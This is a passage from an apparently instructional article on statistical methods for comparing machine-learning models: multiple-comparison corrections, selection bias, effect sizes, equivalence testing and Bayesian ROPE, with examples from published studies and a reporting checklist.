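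| Step | Model | Raw p | Cut-off | Result | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | NuTime | < 0.001 | 0.0071 | significant | 0.002 |
| 2 | MOMENT-Small | 0.011 | 0.0083 | stop here | 0.066 |
| 3 | UniTS | 0.021 | 0.0100 | not significant | 0.107 |
| 4 | Mantis | 0.053 | 0.0125 | not significant | 0.210 |
| 5 | MOMENT-Large | 0.075 | 0.0167 | not significant | 0.225 |
| 6 | MantisV2 | 0.116 | 0.0250 | not significant | 0.233 |
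| 7 | MOMENT-Base | 0.143 | 0.0500 | not significant | 0.233 |

Three raw p-values are below 0.05, but only NuTime's is below its cut-off. The adjusted p-values give the same results but can each be compared directly with 0.05. Each one is the raw p-value multiplied by the number of tests remaining at that step, for example 6 × 0.011 = 0.066. An adjusted value can't be smaller than the one before it, so MOMENT-Base has 0.233 instead of 0.143.

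Relaxing the cut-off still keeps the chance of any false rejection at or below 5%. Suppose that pretraining makes no difference for four of the seven models. Before the procedure wrongly rejects the null hypothesis for any of these four, it can have rejected it for at most the other three, so at least four tests remain and the cut-off is at most 0.05/4. The chance that any of the four p-values falls below 0.05/4 is at most 4 × 0.05/4, or 5%. The argument works for any number of true null hypotheses, and it doesn't need the tests to be independent, which matters here because all seven models use nearly the same data sets.

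Every difference that is significant under Bonferroni's correction is also significant under Holm's, which sometimes finds more. Demšar's example compares three tuned versions of a decision-tree program with the original, giving p-values of 0.016, 0.019 and 0.607. The Bonferroni cut-off is 0.017 for all three, so only the first is significant. Holm's second cut-off is 0.025, so the second is significant too.

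The correction should count only the tests needed to answer the question. Demšar points out that someone who only wants to know whether new versions improve on the original shouldn't test every pair. With three new versions and one original, that means three tests instead of six, so the correction reduces power less.

Each of the seven tests covers one model, so a single significant result doesn't show that pretraining usually fails to help. Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim also ran one signed-rank test on all 183 pairs of scores, which gave p < 0.001. They treat it as secondary because the same data sets appear up to seven times, and data sets that are hard for one model's pretrained weights are often hard for the others' too. On HandMovementDirection, for instance, pretraining reduced the accuracy of five of the seven models.

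Averaging the seven models' gains within each data set gives a test of the overall question that avoids this repetition. All seven have published scores on 24 data sets, and 19 of the 24 averaged differences favour pretraining. The mean gain is 2.6 points, with a 95% t-interval from 0.4 to 4.9, and the signed-rank test gives a p-value just under 0.01. The evidence that pretraining helps these models on average is therefore fairly good, but weaker than the pooled p-value suggests. A single test of this kind, planned in advance, would also have needed no correction.

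The result applies to frozen networks. Fine-tuning might use information in the pretrained weights that a simple classifier can't, and training the random-weight network might close the gap. Beating the same network with random weights is also a low standard. On the same 24 data sets, ROCKET, which uses random filters and no pretraining, averaged 75.4%, while the best pretrained model, Mantis, averaged 73.1%. In Jeon and colleagues' tests on brain recordings, no pretrained model recognised emotions or imagined movements better than a classifier trained on the signal's power in five frequency bands. Including a strong simple method as a second control helps show whether a gain only reflects a weak baseline.

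### Testing only the best variant

Researchers often try several versions of a method and run a significance test only on the one with the highest score. The p-value then does not account for this selection.

Coetzer, Schreuder and Bosman (2026), in *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning*, tested whether a pretrained network learns a new task better if some of its weights are reset first. They reset the 5%, 10% or 25% of weights closest to zero and chose the new values in four ways, giving 12 settings. They tried these on three networks and three image data sets, planning ten runs for each case. For each of the nine combinations of network and data set, they used a Mann-Whitney test on the runs to compare the plain pretrained network with the top-scoring setting.

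The best of the 12 settings had a higher mean accuracy than the plain network in eight of the nine combinations, which is what luck would produce. If the plain network and the 12 settings were all equally good, the plain network would come first only one time in 13.

The same search inflates the false positive rate. If no setting had any effect, the best of the 12 would still give a one-sided p-value below 0.05 about 27% of the time, according to a normal approximation that allows for the shared comparison group. Two of the four ways of choosing new values consistently made the networks worse, so perhaps only six settings had a realistic chance of being the best. With six settings, the rate would still be about 19%.

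Four of the nine accuracy tests gave p-values below 0.05, and the lowest was 0.0096. None of the four would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. The threshold would be 0.0042 when correcting for the 12 settings within a single combination, and 0.0056 when correcting only for the nine combinations.

Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. For one network and data set, the accuracies were 71.8% and 71.6%, with standard deviations of about 0.9 points. With ten roughly normal runs each, the one-sided p-value should be about 0.34, but the paper reports 0.045. One setting has an average training time of 100.667 epochs. Ten whole numbers can't have that average, so the number of runs probably varies between settings.

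Researchers can also choose which part of a network to use. Jeon and colleagues measured how well a simple classifier performs on the outputs of each internal layer of a pretrained network. Such studies often report the best layer. Choosing that layer by its test score instead of its validation score raised the reported result by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191. In 9 of 36 cases, the two ways of choosing led to opposite conclusions about whether an internal layer was better than the final one.

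As with seeds, the researchers can choose the variant on validation data and then compare it with the control in new runs on a separate test set. This needs only one test but requires extra training. Alternatively, they can test every variant against the control and apply Holm's correction across all the tests, including those for variants that performed badly. With ten runs per arm, a one-sided Mann-Whitney test can give a p-value as low as 0.000005, so a large improvement could still be significant after correcting for 12 settings.

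## How to state the size and meaning of a difference

People comparing two models usually want to know whether they differ at all, whether the difference is large enough to matter, or whether the models are equivalent. A p-value helps only with the first question. Even a p-value of 0.000005 wouldn't show how much better a new setting is.

Judging whether a difference matters requires a *margin*, the smallest difference that would affect a decision. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, a guide for psychologists, calls it the smallest effect size of interest. Suppose a team would ignore any gap in accuracy under two points. The interval for the gap between models A and B then supports these answers:

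| Interval for B minus A, in points | Do they differ? | By more than 2 points? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 9 | yes | yes | no |
| 0.5 to 6.5 | yes | unclear | unclear |
| 0.3 to 1.5 | yes | no | yes |
| −1.4 to 1.1 | unclear | no | yes |
| −4 to 5 | unclear | unclear | unclear |

An interval from −1.4 to 1.1 isn't significant, but it is more useful to a team deciding whether to switch models than a significant one from 0.5 to 6.5, because it settles the decision. An interval from −4 to 5, which is typical of a test set with a few hundred right-or-wrong items, leaves the decision open. Researchers often report such a result as "no difference". Lakens found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and in almost all of them the claim rested on a non-significant result.

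### Points, ranks and standard deviations

The mean paired difference with its interval is usually the best summary because it is in the same units as the score. It should appear next to both models' scores. Williams points out that a one-point gain in accuracy removes a fifth of the errors of a model that is 95% accurate, but matters much less for one that is 75% accurate.

For rank tests, the matching estimate is the *Hodges-Lehmann estimate*. With paired scores it is the pseudo-median, and with separate groups it is the median of all differences between a score in one group and a score in the other. Its confidence interval contains every shift that the test would not reject. For the eight pairs of Dice scores, the interval runs from the fourth smallest to the fourth largest of the 36 averages whose median is the pseudo-median.

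These are the common measures for that example, with and without the pairing:

| Measure | Ignoring the pairing | Using the pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, in Dice points | 4.25 (−14 to 23) | 4.25 (1.8 to 6.7) |
| Hodges-Lehmann, in Dice points | 4.5 (−15 to 24) | 4.5 (1.5 to 7.0) |
| Cohen's d | 0.25 | 1.46 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.125 | 0.94 |

The Hodges-Lehmann estimate is close to the mean difference here, but the two can have opposite signs. Network D's mean Dice score is six points below network C's because of its two failures, but the Hodges-Lehmann estimate is eight points in D's favor. A paper that reports a Mann-Whitney p-value should also report this estimate, and the means too if large failures matter.

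For separate groups, the *rank-biserial correlation*, which Arawjo's software reports with rank tests, is the same as Cliff's delta. For paired scores, it is the difference between the positive and negative rank sums divided by their total, here (35 − 1)/36 = 0.94. Like the probability of superiority, it measures how consistently one model wins, so it would still be 0.94 if every difference were a tenth as large.

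### Why "small" and "large" mislead

*Cohen's d* is the mean difference divided by a standard deviation. The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested the labels "small" for 0.2, "medium" for 0.5 and "large" for 0.8. In the eight-image example, d is 0.25 when divided by the standard deviation of the scores and 1.46 when divided by the standard deviation of the paired differences, so the same 4.25-point difference could be called "small" or very "large". Lakens notes that the paired version has no agreed benchmarks.

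*Cohen's g*, for right-or-wrong answers, is the better model's share of the discordant items (those only one model gets right), minus one half. Williams gives the labels as "negligible" below 0.05, "small" up to 0.15, "medium" up to 0.25 and "large" above that. The same gap in accuracy can get different labels. If two models disagree on 14 of 200 questions and split them 11 to 3, the gap is four points and g is 0.29, a "large" effect. If they disagree on 32 and split them 20 to 12, the gap is still four points but g is 0.125, a "small" one. In Williams's Turkish-English test, a gap of 16 points is only "medium" (g = 0.18).

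Labels such as "large" are least useful when the differences come from repeated seeds. Roy and colleagues report a paired d of 1.45 for the gain from additional pretraining over ten seeds, almost twice the threshold for "large". The standard deviation used to calculate that d reflects only how much the gain varied between seeds on the same 150 comments. When d is calculated across comments instead, using the counts at seed 42, it is about 0.13.

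More controlled experiments can produce implausibly large values of Cohen's d. *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule* (2026), a comparison of two ways of combining sensor readings, reports d from 4.6 to 14.9, although the raw differences were between 0.001 and 0.070 on a scale from 0 to 1. It explains that Cohen's labels come from studies of people, who vary widely, while fixed seeds can nearly eliminate variation and so inflate d without limit. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of when language models should use tools instead of longer reasoning, reports values above 30 from three runs and warns against reading them as ordinary effect sizes.

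A paired d is still useful for planning, because it determines how many pairs a study needs. For reporting, the gain in points, its standard deviation over seeds and the number of seeds won are easier to interpret.

### Choosing a margin in advance

Researchers should base a margin on the decision that the comparison will inform and fix it before seeing the results. Otherwise they can choose one just wide enough to contain their interval.

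The most natural basis for the margin is often the extra computing or work a method requires. If pretraining takes a month of computing, the margin is the smallest gain that would justify that month. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, apply this reasoning to two ways of training an image model. One method is more complicated to implement and tune, and they judged a gain below 0.01 in AUROC too small to justify the extra work. They acknowledge that this margin was chosen only at the analysis stage of the original study.

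*Disagreement between annotators* shows how precise the reference answers are. Neubauer, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Claustrum Segmentation in T2-weighted Neonatal Brain MRI Using Transfer Learning*, trained networks to outline the claustrum, a thin sheet of grey matter, in brain scans of newborns. When the same person outlined ten scans twice, the median Dice overlap between the two attempts was 81.8%. Between two people it was 70.5%. A gap of one Dice point between networks is small by comparison. However, disagreement between annotators can't justify a margin by itself, because annotators' random disagreements average out over many scans, while a network that always draws the claustrum slightly too small will bias every volume measurement.

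*Clinical need* may require a different unit. If doctors will plan radiotherapy from the outlines, a margin in millimetres at the tumour's edge is more relevant than one in Dice points. The margin can also be one-sided. A hospital considering a cheaper model needs to know only that it isn't much worse, which a *non-inferiority test* checks.

Some researchers use statistical conventions instead. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) mentions a rule of half a standard deviation, which would have been 0.44 points on its five-point rating scale, but adopts a stricter 0.25. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) uses twice a tolerance measured in its own experiments. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of five percentage points and repeats the tests with three and seven, so readers can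 see how much the results depend on the margin.

When there is no practical or theoretical basis for choosing a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study could reliably detect. With 150 items and 20% of them discordant, that would be about ten points. Lakens accepts this because such a wide margin makes it obvious how little the study can rule out. Knopov and Shvai treat the margin as a judgement about practical consequences rather than detectability. Their rule is better for model comparisons, because a small test set doesn't make a ten-point loss harmless.

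The equivalence margin should also be consistent with a paper's other claims. *The Deterministic Horizon* tests equivalence within five points but also uses five points as its threshold for a real preference effect. It acknowledges that models could pass the equivalence test and still show an effect of that size.

### Two one-sided tests

The usual way to test equivalence comes from drug research, where companies need to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. Unlike an ordinary test, the *two one-sided tests* procedure (TOST) assumes that the difference is at least as large as the margin, and the data have to rule this out in both directions:

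1. Test whether B is worse than A by the margin or more. The test statistic is the observed gap plus the margin, divided by the standard error.
2. Test whether B is better than A by the margin or more. The test statistic is the observed gap minus the margin, divided by the standard error.
3. Claim equivalence only if both one-sided p-values are below 0.05. The larger one is the p-value for equivalence.

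This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margins. The level is 90% because the interval leaves out 5% at each end. The two tests need no correction for multiple testing, because both must reject their null hypotheses. If the true difference lies outside the margins, at least one of those hypotheses is true, and the chance of wrongly rejecting it is at most 5%.

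Suppose models A and B disagree on 60 of 300 questions, with B right on 31 and A right on 29. McNemar's test gives p ≈ 0.80, but this does not show that the models are equal. B's accuracy is 0.7 points higher, with a standard error of 2.6 points, so the 90% interval for the difference runs from −3.6 to 4.9 points. The data support equivalence within five points but not within two.

Two models can be equivalent within a chosen margin and still appear to differ. In the audio study, the 90% interval for the difference between listeners' ratings of a small trained model and a larger commercial one was 0.002 to 0.229. The interval excludes zero, so there is probably a real difference, but it lies within the margin of 0.25, so the difference is too small to matter by the study's standard.

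*Efficient Transformer-Inspired Variants of Physics-Informed Deep Operator Networks* (2025) uses a rank-based version, which applies the signed-rank test to per-item differences with the margin as the reference value. Like the ordinary signed-rank test, it is insensitive to rare failures. If a new network matches the old one on 95 scans and scores 0.5 lower in Dice on the other five, the rank-based procedure finds them equivalent within two points, even though the mean loss is 2.5 points.

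### What a claim of equivalence costs

For right-or-wrong answers, the number of items needed for 80% power is

n ≈ (1.645 + 1.28)² × d/δ² ≈ 8.6 × d/δ²,

where d is now the share of discordant items and δ the margin. The 1.645 comes from the one-sided tests. The 1.28 replaces the 0.84 in the formula for detecting a difference, because an unlucky measurement can now miss on either side, which leaves 10% for each.

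| Margin | 10% discordant | 20% discordant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8,600 items | 17,100 items |
| 2 points | 2,100 items | 4,300 items |
| 3 points | 950 items | 1,900 items |
| 5 points | 340 items | 690 items |

**Showing that two models' accuracies are within two points of each other takes about 4,300 items** for 80% power, if the models are equally accurate and exactly one of them is right on 20% of items. If their accuracies really differ by one point, it takes about 12,400. With 300 items and equally accurate models, the smallest margin that can be shown with 80% power is 7.6 points.

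Comparing Dice scores takes fewer items. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.10, about 210 independent images are enough to show equivalence within two points.

Claims about training methods also need enough runs. Knopov and Shvai analysed a comparison with two runs per method and mean AUROCs of 0.702 and 0.708. The 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to 0.043, far beyond the margin of 0.01. From the spread between runs, they calculated that even identical methods would pass the equivalence test only about 3% of the time with two runs each. Raising that to 80% would take 12 runs per method, or about 42 if the true gap were the observed 0.006.

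The number of runs needed to show that two methods are equivalent depends heavily on the task. Knopov and Shvai examined 25 copies of BERT that other researchers had pretrained separately and then fine-tuned to recognise whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on this task's 277 test items had a standard deviation of 6.1 points across runs. With that much variation, showing equivalence within one point would take 636 runs per method, and showing it within five points would take 27.

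A small pilot can estimate the spread, but planning directly from its estimate can leave a study with less power than intended. In Knopov and Shvai's simulations, studies planned from pilots of five runs per method showed equivalence between identical methods only 60% to 66% of the time, instead of the planned 80%. Planning from an upper confidence bound on the variance raised this to between 78% and 80% but required more runs.

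Three runs are rarely enough to show that a difference is negligible. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), a pilot with three seeds gave gains of 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069. The paper rightly treats this interval as too wide to rule out a practical benefit. *The Deterministic Horizon* passed an equivalence test on three runs, but those runs differ only through random variation on the company's servers, so they can't show how the result would change with new tasks or retrained models.

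### The region of practical equivalence

Williams recommends a Bayesian method instead. It starts from a *prior*, a distribution that expresses what is plausible before the data, and updates it with the test results to get a *posterior* distribution for the true difference. The *region of practical equivalence* (ROPE) is the range of differences inside the margin. The posterior gives the probability that the true difference lies inside this region, above it or below it, and Williams uses a threshold such as 0.95:

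- if at least 95% of the probability is inside the region, the models are practically equivalent
- if at least 95% is beyond one end, the model on that side is practically better
- otherwise, the data can't decide

Williams's comparison on mouse videos shows why the "can't decide" outcome is useful. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, had a 0.326 probability of being better than a small neural network by more than the margin. The probability that the two were equivalent was 0.660, and the probability that the neural network was better was 0.014. A reader who saw only the t-test's p = 0.38 and the "negligible" d could easily have concluded that the classifiers were equally good, and missed the roughly one-in-three chance that logistic regression was practically better.

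The method can also be more conservative than a significance test. For pairs of sentences mixing Danish and English, McNemar's test gave p = 0.045, but the posterior probability was only 57% that the graph network was better than the language model by enough to matter in practice, and 43% that the two were equivalent in practice. Williams therefore could not decide between the two conclusions.

*How to choose between different Bayesian posterior indices for hypothesis testing* (2020) objects that a region of practical equivalence works only where a field has widely accepted standards for what counts as equivalent. Machine learning mostly has none, and default regions are a poor substitute. Williams's default extends a tenth of the standard deviation of the differences on either side of zero. For Dice differences with a standard deviation of 0.10, that is one point. For right-or-wrong answers,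 the default covers shares of roughly 45% to 55% of the discordant items, which is a margin of about two points of accuracy if 20% of items are discordant and five points if half are. The margin should depend on the purpose of the comparison, but this default makes it depend on how much the models disagree.

An older version of the rule depends on whether the 95% *highest density interval*, the shortest interval containing 95% of the posterior, lies entirely inside or outside the region. *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE) Procedure* (2019) objects that this version gives the same result, "undecided", for an interval almost inside the region and one spread widely across it. Reporting the three probabilities, as Williams does, largely solves this problem.

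The p-value from TOST is not the probability that the models are equivalent. If a paper reports only that TOST rejected both null hypotheses, readers can't tell a p-value of 0.049 from one of 0.0001. A Bayesian analysis gives the probability of equivalence directly, but the result depends on the prior.

The two methods usually agree. *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, a simulation study, finds that researchers can tune equivalence tests, the ROPE and Bayes factors to give nearly identical decisions. Most disagreements come from the thresholds. With the 31-to-29 split and a margin of five points, a prior that treats all gaps as equally likely gives a 93.9% probability of equivalence, just short of the required 95%. TOST finds equivalence with p ≈ 0.047 because it limits the probability beyond each end of the margin to 5%, while the Bayesian rule limits the combined probability beyond both ends to 5%.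 The choice of margin matters far more than the choice between these methods.

### "Comparable" segmentations of newborn brains

Neubauer and colleagues compared a network pretrained on adult brain scans with one trained from scratch. They used five-fold cross-validation on 20 newborn scans, with a signed-rank test for each of three measures:

| Measure (median) | Pretrained | From scratch | p-value |
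|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 78.9% | 79.4% | 0.452 |
| Boundary error (95th percentile) | 1.06 mm | 1.00 mm | 0.016 |
| Similarity of volume | 95.3% | 93.5% | 0.050 |
| Training time | 90 minutes | 17.5 hours | |

The study concluded that the two approaches perform comparably and that pretraining is far more time-efficient. Pretraining clearly saves time, though the 90 minutes exclude the earlier training on adult scans. The tests don't support the claim of comparable performance. The Dice p-value shows only that the study didn't detect a difference in Dice, and the study did detect a difference in boundary error, in favour of training from scratch.

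The study might well have supported a similar conclusion if it had set an equivalence margin and reported an interval. If the typical paired difference in Dice was about half a point, like the gap between the medians, a p-value of 0.452 on 20 scans implies a 90% interval from about 1.7 points worse to 0.7 points better with pretraining, which would show equivalence within two points. But the median paired difference may not equal the gap between medians, and if it was a full point, the interval would be twice as wide. The 20 scores also come from networks with overlapping training sets, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

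The difference in boundary error remains barely significant after Holm's correction for three tests (adjusted p = 0.048). The medians differ by 0.06 mm, about an eighth of the width of one voxel, the smallest unit of the scan. The difference may therefore be real but too small to matter.

Since the benefit of pretraining here was speed, a non-inferiority test would have suited the study best. Neubauer and colleagues could have decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to two Dice points for an elevenfold speedup, then reported whether the interval ruled out a larger loss. A fair conclusion from the published figures is that pretraining saved 16 hours, slightly increased the boundary error, and probably had a small effect on Dice, though the study didn't bound that effect.

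### The Bengali result, reworded

Roy and colleagues put both of their p-values in the abstract and call for confirmation on a larger test set, which is better than most papers manage. But the headline still describes the model with additional pretraining as outperforming the baseline, and as comparable to MuRIL, a model that Google pretrained on 17 Indian languages, because p = 0.589. A version that keeps the claims apart might read:

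> Additional pretraining on unlabelled YouTube comments raised the mean F1 on 150 test comments from 78.1 to 81.6 over ten fine-tuning seeds, a gain of 3.6 points (95% interval over seeds 1.8 to 5.3; paired t-test, p = 0.008 after Holm's correction for six comparisons). It helped on eight of the ten seeds. All ten runs used the same pretraining run. The two models from seed 42 disagreed on 26 comments. The model with additional pretraining got 17 of these right, and its accuracy on the full test set was 5.3 points higher (95% interval −1.3 to 11.9; McNemar mid-p = 0.12). The gain is consistent across fine-tuning seeds on these comments, but the test set is too small to show whether it would hold on new ones. The pretraining text included the test comments without their labels, which may have inflated the gain.

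The comparison with MuRIL also needs an interval. The model with additional pretraining scored 0.25 points higher than MuRIL, and the published t-statistic gives a 90% interval over seeds from −0.6 to 1.1 points. On these 150 comments, the two methods are equivalent within about one point, which p = 0.589 alone does not show. The uncertainty is much larger for new comments. If the two models disagree on about as many comments as the pair from seed 42, the 90% interval for a single pair extends more than five points on each side of the estimated difference.

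The corrected p-values could also mislead. After Holm's correction, the 3.6-point gain from additional pretraining over the baseline is significant (p = 0.008), but MuRIL's 3.3-point gain is not (p = 0.092). That doesn't show that the two models differ.

### Software and a reporting list

Chandrahas's evalci, a recent Python library, works from a table with one row per item and model. It runs paired tests, corrects for multiple comparisons, resamples whole groups of related items and calculates power. It prints the difference, its 95% interval, the p-value and the number of items on one line.

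Arawjo's evalstats chooses methods automatically and does not report statistics on fewer than 15 items. For right-or-wrong answers, it uses the mid-p version of McNemar's test and the Bonett-Price interval. For other scores, its default p-value comes from the signed-rank test while its interval is for the mean difference, so the two can lead to different conclusions when the differences are skewed. It can also use a sample of human labels to correct scores from a language model judge. Arawjo warns against testing uncorrected judge scores, because false positives can be common even when the judge's scores closely match people's.

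For equivalence tests, Lakens provides a spreadsheet and an R package, TOSTER. Williams links to R and Python code for the Bayesian tests.

A line like the one from evalci leaves out several things that a reader needs. A complete report of a comparison gives:

- the unit of analysis, and whether the claim is about new items, new runs or new data sets
- the number of independent units, such as patients, as well as the number of items
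- the number of runs per method, and which parts of training each seed changed
- the test, including its exact form and whether it was paired and two-sided
- both models' scores and the difference between them in the units of the score, with a confidence interval
- the margin, the reason for it and when the researchers chose it
- the number of comparisons, including those for variants, metrics and subsets that the paper leaves out
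- a link to the per-item scores of every run, so that others can run a different test
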